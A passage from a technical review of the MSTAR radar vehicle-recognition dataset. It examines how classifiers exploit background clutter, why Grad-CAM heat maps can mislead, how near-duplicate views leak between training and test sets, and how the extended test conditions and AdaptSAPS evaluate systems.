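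Test accuracy fell in every network, by 3 to 15 points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the random re-weighting, which makes the clutter in the training and test images less alike.

The vehicle affects how bright the grass looks, because the software that converts MSTAR's measurements into ordinary images rescales each chip with the vehicle's bright points included. In the converted training images, the clutter around the BTR70 was on average 2.6 times as bright as the clutter around the ZSU23/4, and some of that difference may come from the vehicles. A network that uses the brightness of the grass may therefore be using a real property of the vehicle. The texture that remained after re-weighting is better evidence that a network relies on the ground.

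These differences in brightness also weaken the evidence from Belloni and colleagues that the network had learned to recognise the ZSU23/4 itself, which it identified with 99 percent accuracy from the vehicle alone. The ZSU23/4 and the D7 normally appear against the darkest ground in the dataset, and they are the only two classes that the network still recognised well once the ground was black. A network that had learned to associate dark ground with these two vehicles would give the same result. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how many other vehicles the network labelled "ZSU23/4" when their surroundings were black.

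### Heat maps from gradients

Grad-CAM, the most common way to draw a heat map for a convolutional network, needs no hidden regions. Inside the network, each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place in the chip. Grad-CAM first calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in a feature map, meaning how much the score would change if that number changed slightly. The average of these gradients is the map's weight:

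w(k) = (1/G²) · Σ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j)

Here y is the class score, A(k, i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and G is the number of cells along each side of the grid. For each cell, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map's value by that map's weight, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the chip and displays it in colour.

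A heat map can make the vehicle look more important than the background even when the background contributes more to the class score, because the background covers many more cells. Suppose the vehicle fills 4 cells of a 64-cell grid, each with a value of 2.0, and grass fills the other 60, each with a value of 0.5. The map shows a bright vehicle on a faint background, but the vehicle cells add up to 8 and the grass cells to 30. In networks that average each feature map just before the final step, as ResNets do, these sums are the regions' contributions to the class score, so here the grass would have supplied 79 percent of it. Li and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work, which calculated the contributions of single pixels and could not show the overall effect of a region.

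Studies that used Grad-CAM on MSTAR have reached opposite conclusions about whether networks use clutter. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied it in 2018 to a network with 97.6 percent accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reported that clutter "plays no role" and that its network used only information from the target. The 2022 paper also used LIME, which hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the network's output, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

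Both results could be correct, since different networks learn different rules from the same chips. But it is hard to show with heat maps that clutter plays no role, because faint values across the background can still add up to a large share of the score. The finding that clutter does play a role is also uncertain, though it fits better with the experiments that hid or re-weighted the clutter.

Many papers use heat maps more casually. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) compared networks on MSTAR by accuracy and resistance to noise, and judged explainability by discussing the Grad-CAM maps of sample images. A few images can't show how often a network relies on clutter, particularly when results for the BTR70 and the ZSU23/4 differ so much. Cui, Yang and colleagues also note in *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class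 Activation Mapping* that such maps are static and cannot show how the highlighted regions vary.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, warns that Grad-CAM is also prone to saturation because it evaluates gradients at a single point. Once a feature has pushed the score as high as it can, changing the feature slightly barely affects the score, so the gradient is close to zero even though the feature decided the answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), on breast MRI, cites earlier findings that some heat-map methods produce similar maps whatever the network has learned, and that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its map.

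Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images*, found that Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some radar images of ships and aircraft. They attributed this to how radar forms images and designed a method that multiplies the network's feature maps by the radar image. Its highlights cover the targets much better. But the multiplication favours bright pixels, which in radar images mostly belong to the target, and Sun and colleagues judged the maps largely by how well they covered the target. If the network did use the background, this method would tend to hide that.

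Some networks contain something similar to a heat map, an attention module that learns to strengthen some areas of an image and weaken others. Several groups have added one to suppress clutter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, found that one widely used attention module strengthened the clutter in some MSTAR images. Clutter helps to predict the class in the training data, so training on the labels alone does not teach the module to suppress it.

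*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) breaks a network's internal features into scattering centres and expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of them, instead of using heat maps. An analyst can compare a named reflector with the real vehicle more easily than a coloured patch on a heat map. However, grass has few strong reflectors, so this kind of explanation may not capture a network's use of grass texture.

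### Where the vehicle ends and the clutter begins

All the figures for clutter depend on where the researchers drew the edge of the clutter. Belloni et al. and Li et al. both used the SARbake masks, whose makers projected 3D computer models of the vehicles onto the image plane. Li et al. acknowledge that some of these masks don't match the radar image. Where a mask is too small, parts of the vehicle count as clutter, and the clutter's share comes out too high. Because both studies used the same masks, their agreement doesn't rule out this error.

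Even a perfect outline of the vehicle would miss some of its echoes. A radar pulse can bounce off both the ground and the vehicle before it returns to the antenna. This longer path, called multipath, delays the echo, so the processor places it farther away than the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues point out that such echoes can carry information about the height of the reflecting parts, so a network that uses pixels just outside the vehicle may be learning about the vehicle's shape.

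Multipath can't account for everything, because Shaya's network identified most of the vehicles from distant grass alone. But his experiment can't show how much of the clutter's share in Belloni and colleagues' network, or in Li and colleagues' eight, came from distant grass and how much from echoes next to the vehicle. Calculating separate Shapley values for a narrow ring around the vehicle and for the ground beyond it would help separate the two.

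### Why clutter can look both essential and unnecessary

When Belloni and colleagues hid the clutter from a trained network, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Shaya, and separately Heiligers and Huizing, trained networks on images with most or all of the clutter removed, and those networks scored above 97 percent. These results seem to conflict on how much a network needs the clutter.

A network trained on whole chips can learn a rule that combines vehicle and grass, and nothing in its training prepares it for chips without grass. If the grass is removed at test time, the rule fails, even though the vehicle alone contains enough information for a different rule. A network trained only on vehicles has to learn that second rule. The 33 percent is therefore weak evidence of how recognisable the vehicles are.

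The same difference explains why the clutter looks weaker at test time. Belloni and colleagues' network, trained on chips that always included the vehicle, scored 23 percent from clutter alone. Shaya's stronger network scored 73 percent despite being trained on less ground, because it had only clutter to learn from.

To measure how much a network relies on the ground, researchers need to change the ground while keeping the image realistic. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a mammography study, fills in a lesion from the surrounding tissue and measures how far the classifier's score drops. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, which removes the part of the effect that any alteration would cause. On MSTAR, a researcher could replace the vehicle with grass and compare the drop in score with that from replacing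 equally large patches of grass. The replacement would need realistic speckle, because a smooth patch would be as unfamiliar to the network as a black one.

Researchers can also swap the ground around the vehicle. Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent when Geng and colleagues did this with the clutter in the test chips. The boundary between the vehicle and the new clutter can itself cause errors, but the vehicle stays visible and no part of the chip is blackened. A drop this large is therefore stronger evidence that networks trained on MSTAR use the ground than any of the losses from blackened chips.

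## Near-identical views in the training and test sets

MSTAR would still be an easy test even with the grass removed from every chip, because almost every test chip shows a vehicle that the network has already seen from almost the same direction. A classifier can score well by matching each test chip to the most similar training chip, without learning what T62s have in common.

### How alike neighbouring views are

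A class with 299 training chips spread around a full circle has one view about every 1.2 degrees. Turning a seven-metre tank by that much moves its front end sideways by about 7 centimetres, or just over a third of a pixel. A bush eight metres behind the tank moves by less than one pixel.

The bright points change faster than the outline, since a metal edge one metre long can lose its echo within a degree. But at MSTAR's resolution, the line of sight turns through about three degrees during each image, and an edge looks bright if it faces the radar at any point in that turn. Two images 1.2 degrees apart share 1.8 of their three degrees, or 60 percent, so most of the edges that are bright in one are also bright in the other. Images more than three degrees apart share no viewing directions.

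### Random splits

If a researcher pools all the chips of one vehicle and puts a random 70 percent in the training set, each neighbour of a test chip in aspect angle has a 30 percent chance of being in the test set too. The chance that the neighbours on both sides are in the test set is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, so 91 percent of test chips have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. For the nearest two neighbours on each side, the figure is 1 − 0.3⁴, or more than 99 percent.

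*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), an image benchmark for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, measures this overlap as a leakage rate, the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. A random split of its images had a rate of 0.75. Its actual split keeps each group of near-duplicates on one side, so the rate is zero by construction. To find the groups, the benchmark reduces each image to a 64-bit summary of its appearance and groups images whose summaries differ from that of a central image in at most six bits. MSTAR doesn't need this step because every chip comes with its aspect angle.

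Shaya never re-splits chips at random for this reason, but others do. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images*, compared six pretrained networks on eight MSTAR targets by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the chips into five parts and trains five times, leaving out a different part each time. They mention no held-out depression angle. With four-fifths of the chips available for training, 96 percent of the remaining chips would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The best network, a ConvNeXt, averaged 99.87 percent and the weakest 95.83 percent.

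There seems to be no published comparison of the two splits using the same network, so it is hard to say how much the random split added. It can't have added much to the best score, because ConvNeXt-Small already reaches 99.1 percent on the standard split. A random split could inflate scores more on a harder dataset such as ATRNet-STAR, whose standard test divides the chips 70/30 at random.

Duplicates don't always inflate a score noticeably. *MMATR-X* (2026) found identical images on both sides of the official split of SAR-AIRcraft-1.0, a set of radar images of aircraft. The error carried over into two larger collections built from it. Removing the overlapping images from the test set of one, SARDet-100K, lowered the detection score by only 0.1 points. Many images in that test set had no duplicate, whereas nearly every MSTAR test chip has a close match in the training set.

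Validation sets, which researchers use to decide when to stop training, usually have the same flaw. Shaya and *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) both set aside a random tenth of the training chips, and about 99 percent of those chips have an immediate neighbour among the other nine-tenths. A validation set chosen this way can show that training has converged, but it is unlikely to reveal that the network will fail on another vehicle of the same type.

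### What two degrees of depression change

The standard split uses chips taken at a 17-degree depression angle for training and chips taken at 15 degrees for testing, so the two sets share no depression angle. *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition MultiCategory SAR Image Classification* (2024) argues that this requires a network to generalise more, because the training and test data weren't collected under the same circumstances.

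This is a fair point against random splits, but two degrees change the image very little. The shadow of a tank 2.2 metres high lengthens by one metre, or about five pixels, and the top of its turret moves by less than half a pixel. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the two sets also have almost identical aspect angles, with the vehicles in the same configuration and positions.

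If the 299 training views are evenly spaced, no test view is more than 0.6 degrees from one of them in aspect angle. For the BMP2 and T72 vehicles, with about 230 views each, the limit is 0.8 degrees. The standard split therefore covers the aspect angles more completely than a random split, which leaves some gaps.

### One vehicle per class

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 widely used time-series datasets, distinguishes two tasks that need different splits. Class recognition means naming the class of subjects that were absent from training, so all recordings of a subject must be on the same side of the split. Instance recognition means identifying a known subject, and requires new recordings of that subject for testing. In 24 of the 128 datasets, the split did not meet the requirement for its task.

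Eight of MSTAR's classes contain only one vehicle each, so no split of the data can test whether a network recognizes those classes rather than the individual vehicles. More chips of the one T62, serial number A51, would teach a network more about that tank but not how other T62s differ from it. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies physical objects designed to fool radar classifiers, chose MSTAR partly because it shows the same scene repeatedly from different angles. Those repeated views are useful for studying the effect of viewing angle, but they make the dataset a poor sample of tanks.

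Vehicles of the same type can look quite different to a radar because their side skirts, fuel barrels and turret positions vary. Camus and colleagues note that a small change in geometry can have a large effect on the radar image. MSTAR allows a test of this only for the BMP2 and T72, which have three vehicles each. Camus and colleagues trained a convolutional network on all ten classes, but with only one BMP2 and one T72, and tested it on all three vehicles of both types. The table shows the percentage recognised correctly, averaged over 100 training runs.

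| Class | Vehicle in training | Same vehicle at 15° | Two other vehicles at 15° |
|---|---|---|---|
| T72 | 132 | 93.1 | 64.8 and 65.0 |
| T72 | 812 | 96.1 | 72.0 and 72.4 |
| T72 | S7 | 91.0 | 70.9 and 84.3 |
| BMP2 | 9563 | 77.5 | 60.1 and 60.4 |
| BMP2 | 9566 | 83.4 | 72.8 and 60.5 |
| BMP2 | C21 | 80.5 | 81.9 and 69.8 |

On average, accuracy fell from 93 to 72 percent for the T72 and from 80 to 68 percent for the BMP2. The drops varied a lot, and the network trained on BMP2 C21 recognised vehicle 9563 slightly better than C21 itself. With only three vehicles of each type, these averages are a rough guide to the network's accuracy on a fourth. Camus and colleagues also stress that the experiment covers just two classes. The network design dates from 2015, and a newer one might lose less accuracy.

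The experiment also can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar vehicle from that of unfamiliar ground, because a T72 that is new to the network probably stands on a new patch of grass. Some of the 22-point loss for the T72 may come from the grass. Repeating the test on vehicles cut out along their outlines would show how much.

The test that the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory published for MSTAR was stricter than the one most researchers now use. *Automatic Target Recognition Using HNeT* (English, 2001), a Canadian defence research report, describes the three-class version. A classifier was trained on images of one BMP2, one BTR70 and one T72 taken at a 17-degree depression angle, then tested on images of every vehicle of those types taken at 15 degrees. By the counts in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, about 57 percent of those test images show a vehicle that was not in training. The MSTAR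 program's own classifier identified 89 percent of the targets correctly, and HNeT, the commercial program English was evaluating, identified 95 percent. Both figures exclude the 10 percent of target images that the rules let a classifier reject as "other". In the three-class test that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list as the most common, all the vehicles appear in both the training and test sets.

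SAMPLE, the other public source of measured images of military ground vehicles, can't fill this gap. It has only one vehicle per class (*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, 2026), and its images cover only aspect angles from 10 to 80 degrees.

### Centred vehicles

The vehicle is centred in every MSTAR chip. Its position doesn't reveal the class, but it makes classification easier than it would be in use, where another program has to find the vehicle first and estimate its centre. Camus and colleagues note that this is difficult in radar images because parts of the vehicle are invisible.

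Camus and colleagues found that convolutional networks tolerate shifts in a target's position poorly when the training images are all centred in the same way, even though the networks apply the same filters across the whole image. They trained ResNet18 on simulated images of the ten MSTAR classes and tested it on the real 15-degree chips, where the vehicles don't line up exactly with the simulated ones. Its accuracy averaged 23.5 percent. Randomly shifting the training images by up to five pixels in each direction raised this to 43.1 percent. With adversarial training, which adds small disturbances chosen to cause errors, the same shifts raised accuracy from 27.2 to 54.5 percent.

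SAMPLE hides this difficulty. Its creators shifted each measured image to line up with the simulated image of the same vehicle at the same angle. Doing this in practice would require knowing which vehicle is in the image before classifying it.

Randomly shifting the training images is a simple remedy. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* also shifted the test chips, making ten copies of each chip and filling the exposed edges with mirrored pixels. But the grass moves with the vehicle, so shifting doesn't remove the link between them. Shaya's background-only network still classified most of the vehicles correctly, even though he shifted its training images by up to eight pixels.

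### Splits that withhold more

A researcher can remove near-duplicate views by holding out blocks of aspect angle instead of single chips. For a class with 299 views, three separate blocks of 36 degrees contain about 90 test chips. The chips at the edges of each block still have close neighbours in training, so the researcher also drops the two training chips nearest each edge. This leaves a gap of about 3.6 degrees, so no test image shares viewing directions with a training image. It discards 12 chips per class, or 4 percent, and leaves about 197 for training.

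The larger drawback is that the network gets no training views from 108 of the 360 degrees. At the centre of a block, the nearest training view is about 20 degrees away, and the bright points may have changed completely. *Pose-informed deep learning method for SAR ATR* (2020) even trains separate networks for different orientations. A military user would try to collect reference images from all sides, so a block test may be harder than actual use. A low score would show that the network depends on close views, but it wouldn't predict accuracy when the network has close views from every side.

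Held-out blocks can also leak into the training set through mirror images. Many vehicles are roughly symmetrical, so a flipped chip of the left side resembles a chip of the right side. Shaya, among others, flips training images horizontally to add variety. A researcher who does this should hold out each block together with its mirror image on the other side of the vehicle.

Holding out serial numbers is the only one of these methods that tests recognition of a vehicle type. On the full ten-class split, keeping one BMP2 and one T72 for training removes about 920 of the 3,671 training chips and leaves about 780 test chips that show vehicles absent from training. This can't be done for the other eight classes. Overall accuracy would therefore mix a quarter of hard cases with three-quarters of easy ones, and the two groups need separate scores. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for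 Aerial Image Classification* divides its test set into seen and unseen serial numbers.

Holding out whole flights would also change the ground and the weather, but the way the data were collected mostly rules this out. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists where each of its vehicles was imaged, based on records in the image files. Its BMP2, BTR60 and BTR70 were imaged at Redstone Arsenal in 1995, and its other vehicles at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 1996. Because none of its classes was imaged at both sites, holding out one site would leave the classes imaged there with no training images.

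The paper's model confused the BMP2 and the BTR70 more than any other pair. Both classes came from the 1995 collection, and they were the only two whose images the researchers converted to JPEG themselves. The researchers suspect that the model learned traces of the conversion or some other peculiarity of that collection.

The T72 may be an exception. This paper used a fourth T72, serial number A64, which was imaged at Eglin and is not in the standard split. If the three T72s in that split were imaged at Redstone with the BMP2s, as their similar chip counts suggest, a researcher could train on T72s from one site and test on a T72 from the other.

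## Standard and extended operating conditions

Besides the standard test, papers on MSTAR usually report scores under extended operating conditions, such as a changed depression angle. Most of these conditions leave the ground around the vehicle unchanged, so a classifier that still does well may not have learned to recognize the vehicles themselves.

### Where the extended conditions come from

The MSTAR program drew up the extended conditions to test its own recognition system. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, gave the program's goals as robust recognition of many targets, including targets that were partly hidden, had moved parts or carried different equipment. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, described the resulting test conditions, designed to reflect real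 battlefields. The conditions cover all aspect angles and a range of depression angles. They also vary the squint angle (how far forward or backward from straight sideways the radar looks), the positions of moving parts such as turrets, the equipment on the vehicle, how much of the vehicle is hidden, and the individual vehicle within a type.

A change of ground isn't on this list, perhaps because the MSTAR system used physical models to predict how each vehicle should look, then compared the prediction with the image. Keydel et al. considered this a key advantage because the system could adjust its predictions to new conditions without retraining, while a system that matches images to measured examples is limited to the conditions in those examples. A system that predicts from models has little opportunity to memorise grass, so its testers had less reason to vary the ground. Neural networks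 learn from the measured chips, including the grass, but researchers now test them under conditions designed for model-based systems.

Engineers at the time knew that backgrounds affected target recognition. In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Dudgeon (1998) wrote that backgrounds vary even more than targets and are harder to model, and that ignoring this variation could reduce performance.

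In their 1995 report, Ross and colleagues sorted the factors that affect an image into class factors, which the system tries to determine (such as vehicle type); known factors (such as depression angle); and noise factors, which are unknown and which the system doesn't try to determine (such as dents). A good feature responds strongly to class factors and weakly to noise factors. The ground would naturally count as noise, but if each vehicle type stands on its own patch of grass, a measurement of the grass changes with the class and so looks like a good feature.

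### Extensibility and hidden test data

Extensibility is how well a system performs in conditions its training data did not cover. *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) introduced it alongside accuracy, robustness and utility. Ross and colleagues wanted testers to consider how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions the system has modelled.

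If a system has measured images of a tank at 17 degrees and a computer model that predicts the tank's appearance at any angle, a test at 45 degrees shows whether those predictions hold at an angle with no measured examples. A neural network trained only on 17-degree chips has no such model and has to rely on whatever features of those chips survive at 45 degrees.

The program also had its system evaluated independently. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) reviews three years of these evaluations and discusses what makes an evaluation independent. One safeguard is sequestered data, which are test images that developers never see. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (2002) recommends widely distributing data for development and self-testing, and sequestering a portion so that the government can judge whether a method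 is ready to move towards use.

Anyone can download all of the public MSTAR chips, including the test chips and their labels. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list this among the dataset's flaws, because researchers can adjust a method until it does well on the test images. They suggest a fixed benchmark with hidden labels for both the standard and the extended conditions.

Evaluators also tended to change one condition at a time. Higdon (2001) criticised this practice in a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, because it misses the combined effects of several conditions. With three conditions that are each either present or absent, testing one at a time takes four tests, including the standard one, while testing every combination takes eight.

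An invented example shows why combinations matter. Suppose a system detects 95 percent of tanks in the open, 80 percent of camouflaged tanks and 80 percent of tanks behind earth walls. If the two losses simply added up, it would detect 65 percent of tanks that are both camouflaged and behind a wall. Higdon preferred logistic regression, which works with the odds of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

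Here p is the probability of detection, x₁ is 1 when the tank is camouflaged and 0 otherwise, x₂ is 1 when it is behind a wall and 0 otherwise, and the b's are fitted to the test results. In the example, the odds of detection are 19 to 1 in the open and 4 to 1 under either condition alone. If b₃ is zero, the odds under both are 4 × 4 / 19, or 0.84 to 1, which is a detection rate of 46 percent. Only a test with both conditions can show whether b₃ is zero. Higdon used simulated results, so his thesis supports the method of testing but doesn't show how real radar systems behave.

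### The extended conditions in use on MSTAR

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found more than 33 versions of the extended conditions in papers on MSTAR. The table shows the most common ones.

| Condition | Training chips | Test chips | What the researcher changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression angle | 2S1, BRDM2 and ZSU23/4 at 17° (896) | Same three vehicles at 30° (863) and 45° (909) | Viewing angle |
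| Vehicle variants | BMP2 9563, T72 132, BTR60 and T62 at 17° (1,020) | Two other BMP2s, two other T72s, and the same BTR60 and T62, at 15° (1,246) | Individual BMP2s and T72s |
| Noise | Smaller ten-class split at 17° (2,747) | Same split at 15° (2,425) | Random noise, from 10 down to −10 decibels |
| Occlusion | Same as for noise | Same as for noise | 10 to 50 percent of the target hidden |
| Resolution | Same as for noise | Same as for noise | Resolution coarsened from 0.3 to as much as 0.7 metres |

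The counts at 30 and 45 degrees come from *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a 2004 paper by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross from the Air Force organisations that distributed MSTAR. The survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf lists 878 chips at 45 degrees instead of 909, so chip counts may differ slightly between papers even for the same named test.

A version variant is a different production model, such as a T72 M or a T72 B. A configuration variant carries different equipment, such as fuel barrels or reactive armour (a layer of explosive blocks). An articulation variant has moved parts, such as a turned turret or an open hatch. The public dataset includes eight T72s of other versions, with serial numbers A04 to A64, which are not in the standard split.

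In the variant test above, 468 of the 1,246 test chips show the same BTR60 and T62 that the classifier saw in training. If it labels all of these correctly and scores 90 percent overall, its accuracy on the unfamiliar vehicles is only 84 percent.

### Scores under the extended conditions

Most methods remain accurate at a depression angle of 30 degrees, but nearly all do much worse at 45 degrees. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf listed results for 18 methods published up to 2020, with a median accuracy of 98.7 percent at 30 degrees and 74.4 percent at 45. They give averages of 98.15 and 76.32 percent, but the listed scores average 96.4 and 73.2. At 45 degrees, the best method reached 91.72 percent and the worst 36.32.

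The paper's own method, which combines a convolutional network with sparse representation, was the best of the 18 at 30 degrees, with 99.61 percent, but fell to 70.87 percent at 45 degrees. Sparse representation describes a test chip as a mixture of a few training chips and picks the class whose chips fit best. Most of the methods in the comparison use it, so the results are weak evidence of how the large pretrained networks that came later would perform.

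These scores are hard to compare with those from the standard condition because the tests use different sets of classes. Methods averaged 96.5 percent on the full ten-class standard test and 99.1 percent on the smaller one with a single BMP2 and T72. The typical score at 30 degrees is higher than 96.5 percent, although the condition is supposed to be harder. The depression test has only three classes, a howitzer, a wheeled scout car and an anti-aircraft gun, which differ a lot. Always giving the same answer would score about 33 percent. A fair measure of the drop would test the same three-class network at 15, 30 and 45 degrees.

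Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report mostly high scores on the other conditions. A convolutional network did best on the variant test. Under noise, a method that fuses sparse representation with scattering centres scored highest, though the other leading methods scored almost as well. Most methods scored around 95 percent as the resolution fell, and one convolutional network reached 100 percent.

That last result is hard to explain by the vehicle alone. At a resolution of 0.7 metres, a tank seven metres long and 3.6 metres wide covers about 50 resolution cells, compared with about 280 at 0.3 metres. Dudgeon put the minimum at around 50 to 100 pixels on target. The network might have recognised the targets from so little detail, but its input also included the surrounding ground, because nearly all the methods in this comparison used the full 128 by 128 pixel chip.

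### Whether the ground changes

The MSTAR documentation lists each chip's collection (the 1995 flights in Alabama or the 1996 flights in Florida), scene within that collection, and depression angle. In Wise and colleagues' tables, all chips at 15, 16 and 17 degrees come from scene 1 of their collection, so the standard test never changes the scene.

The Florida collection has chips from scenes 1, 2 and 3 at 30 and 45 degrees, but the ones in the usual depression test probably come from scene 1 too. Their counts almost exactly match those of the test object SLICY, whose list of angles matches the one for scene 1. SLICY has 288 chips at 30 degrees and 303 at 45. The 2S1 and ZSU23/4 also have 288 at 30 degrees, the BRDM2 has 287, and all three have 303 at 45. The aircraft probably imaged all four objects on the same passes. If so, the test moves the radar while the vehicles stay in the same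 field, and perhaps on the same patch of grass.

The dataset contains a change of scene at a constant angle. At 30 and 45 degrees, it includes a smaller second set of images of the BRDM2, ZSU23/4 and T72 A64 from a different scene, with 118 to 133 chips per vehicle and angle. However, the crews had also moved parts of the vehicles, such as the BRDM2's firing rack and the ZSU23/4's turret, gun and radar dish. A classifier's errors on these chips could come from the new ground or the moved parts. Liu and colleagues also describe all the collection sites as grassy, so the new scene is probably another field of grass.

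The T72 gives a stronger test. For nearly all of the eight additional T72s, Wise and colleagues' table lists 274 chips at 15 degrees and 299 at 17, the same counts as for the vehicles known to have been in Florida. This suggests that these T72s were there too. T72 132 probably comes from the Alabama flights, so training on it and testing on the additional T72s probably changes the site, season and vehicle together.

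Florida T72s would be an informative test for a network trained on the four vehicles in the variant test, because the T62 in that set is from Florida and the other three vehicles are probably all from Alabama. A network that relied on the ground, or on other traces of the collection, would tend to label a Florida T72 as a T62, so a high score would be good evidence that the network recognised the vehicle. The common variant test in the survey does not provide this evidence, because it uses T72s 812 and S7, which probably come from the same Alabama flights as T72 132.

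### Why a network that uses clutter can still score well

The occlusion test hides part of the vehicle but leaves all of the grass visible. A network that relies on the grass loses less accuracy than one that relies on the vehicle, so the test can favor shortcut learning. A fair test would hide the same share of the vehicle and also replace the ground.

Noise has nearly the opposite effect, because it hides the grass before the vehicle. Researchers give its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 10 · log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise), where P is average power. Suppose the vehicle fills a twentieth of the chip and is 12 decibels brighter than the grass, or about 16 times as powerful. If the grass has a power of 1, the whole chip averages about 1.75. At a ratio of 0 decibels, the noise also has a power of 1.75, so it is stronger than the grass but much weaker than the vehicle. A high score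 under heavy noise is therefore somewhat better evidence that the network uses the vehicle, but it isn't conclusive, because a network can average over thousands of grass pixels to recover a difference in brightness.

The depression test changes how both the vehicle and the ground appear in the image. A tank's shadow shrinks to about half its 17-degree length at 30 degrees and to less than a third at 45. Objects on the ground also shift relative to the tank, because the radar measures distance along its slanted line of sight. A bush eight metres behind the tank appears 7.7 metres behind it at 17 degrees, 6.9 metres at 30 and 5.7 metres at 45. Compared with 17 degrees, the bush moves by about four MSTAR pixels at 30 degrees and ten at 45.

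A network that recognises the layout of either the grass or the vehicle's bright points might therefore work at 30 degrees and fail at 45. The typical drop from 98.7 to 74.4 percent fits either explanation. The fine grain of the grass is less likely to help at steeper angles, since Dudgeon notes that a change of a few degrees significantly alters the speckle pattern. The grass's average brightness and patchiness may change less.

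Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf saw some evidence against the background explanation in the depression scores, because methods using small crops did about as well as those using whole chips. They attribute this to sparse representation and similar methods, which smooth away the effect of the background. But each method was tested at only one crop size, so differences between methods could hide the effect of the crop. They acknowledge this problem for the variant test.

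Training a classifier on only the backgrounds of the three classes at 17 degrees, then testing it on only the backgrounds at 30 and 45, would answer the question more directly. A score near 33 percent at 45 degrees would suggest that the clutter carries little class information across that change of angle. A score of 60 or 70 percent would mean that a classifier can reach much of the usual accuracy without the vehicle.

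Even without this control, the extended scores are somewhat informative. Most of these methods make many more mistakes at 45 degrees, where the radar looks down more steeply, even on a vehicle they have seen from every side. A method that still scores 92 percent at that angle has found features that survive a large change in the image, which the standard test can't show. The variant test shows whether a network recognises more than one individual vehicle, though Camus and colleagues' results suggest that including familiar vehicles in the average may hide many of the network's errors.

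### AdaptSAPS

In August 2003, the Air Force released a test called AdaptSAPS (the Adaptive SAR ATR Problem Set), which gives a system MSTAR images one at a time and lets it learn as it goes. Wise and colleagues explain that a system might do better if it could adapt after deployment, because its training data may not fully represent the situation in which it will operate.

For each image, the system estimates the probability that a target is present. AdaptSAPS then gives it the correct answer, and the system may update itself before the next image arrives. This feedback simulates review by human analysts, who would sometimes make mistakes. The system has to distinguish targets from other objects and empty ground, but it doesn't have to identify the type of vehicle.

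Initial training is deliberately meagre, with 72 chips of T72 132 at 17 degrees and 72 chips of uniform natural ground such as grass. The system then goes through ten "missions" of 120 images each. Four of them show how the difficulty varies:

| Mission | Targets | Clutter | Confusers | Targets / confusers / clutter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Benign | Normal T72s | Uniform natural ground | None | 40 / 0 / 60 |
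| 2, Baseline | T72s in extended conditions | Edges, corners and uniform built-up areas | SLICY | 40 / 10 / 50 |
| 6, Confusers | T72s in extended conditions | Same as mission 2 | SLICY, truck, bulldozer | 40 / 30 / 30 |
| 10, Hard | All combat vehicle types | Small buildings, vehicles and other isolated man-made objects | SLICY, truck, bulldozer | 40 / 30 / 30 |

The missions change several conditions together, which addresses part of Higdon's criticism. But they all use depression angles of 15 to 17 degrees, so they don't test large changes in that angle.

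The scoring also rewards a system for knowing how sure it should be. The measure is

MOPA = (E + (1 − D)) / 2

where lower is better. D is the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, which is 1 for perfect separation of targets from everything else and 0.5 for guessing. E is the average gap between the probabilities the system reported and the share of images that really were targets, calculated over five equally large groups of images. A system that ignored the images and always answered "40 percent" would have a D of 0.5. Its E would be about 0.1, purely from chance differences between groups of 24 images, so its score would be about 0.3. AdaptSAPS reports the measure for each quarter of a mission as well, so that a researcher can see whether the system improves.

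To guard against shortcuts, Wise and colleagues removed from each test image's header any information an operational system wouldn't have, and told researchers not to use their knowledge of the MSTAR collections to exploit the site, time or position recorded there.

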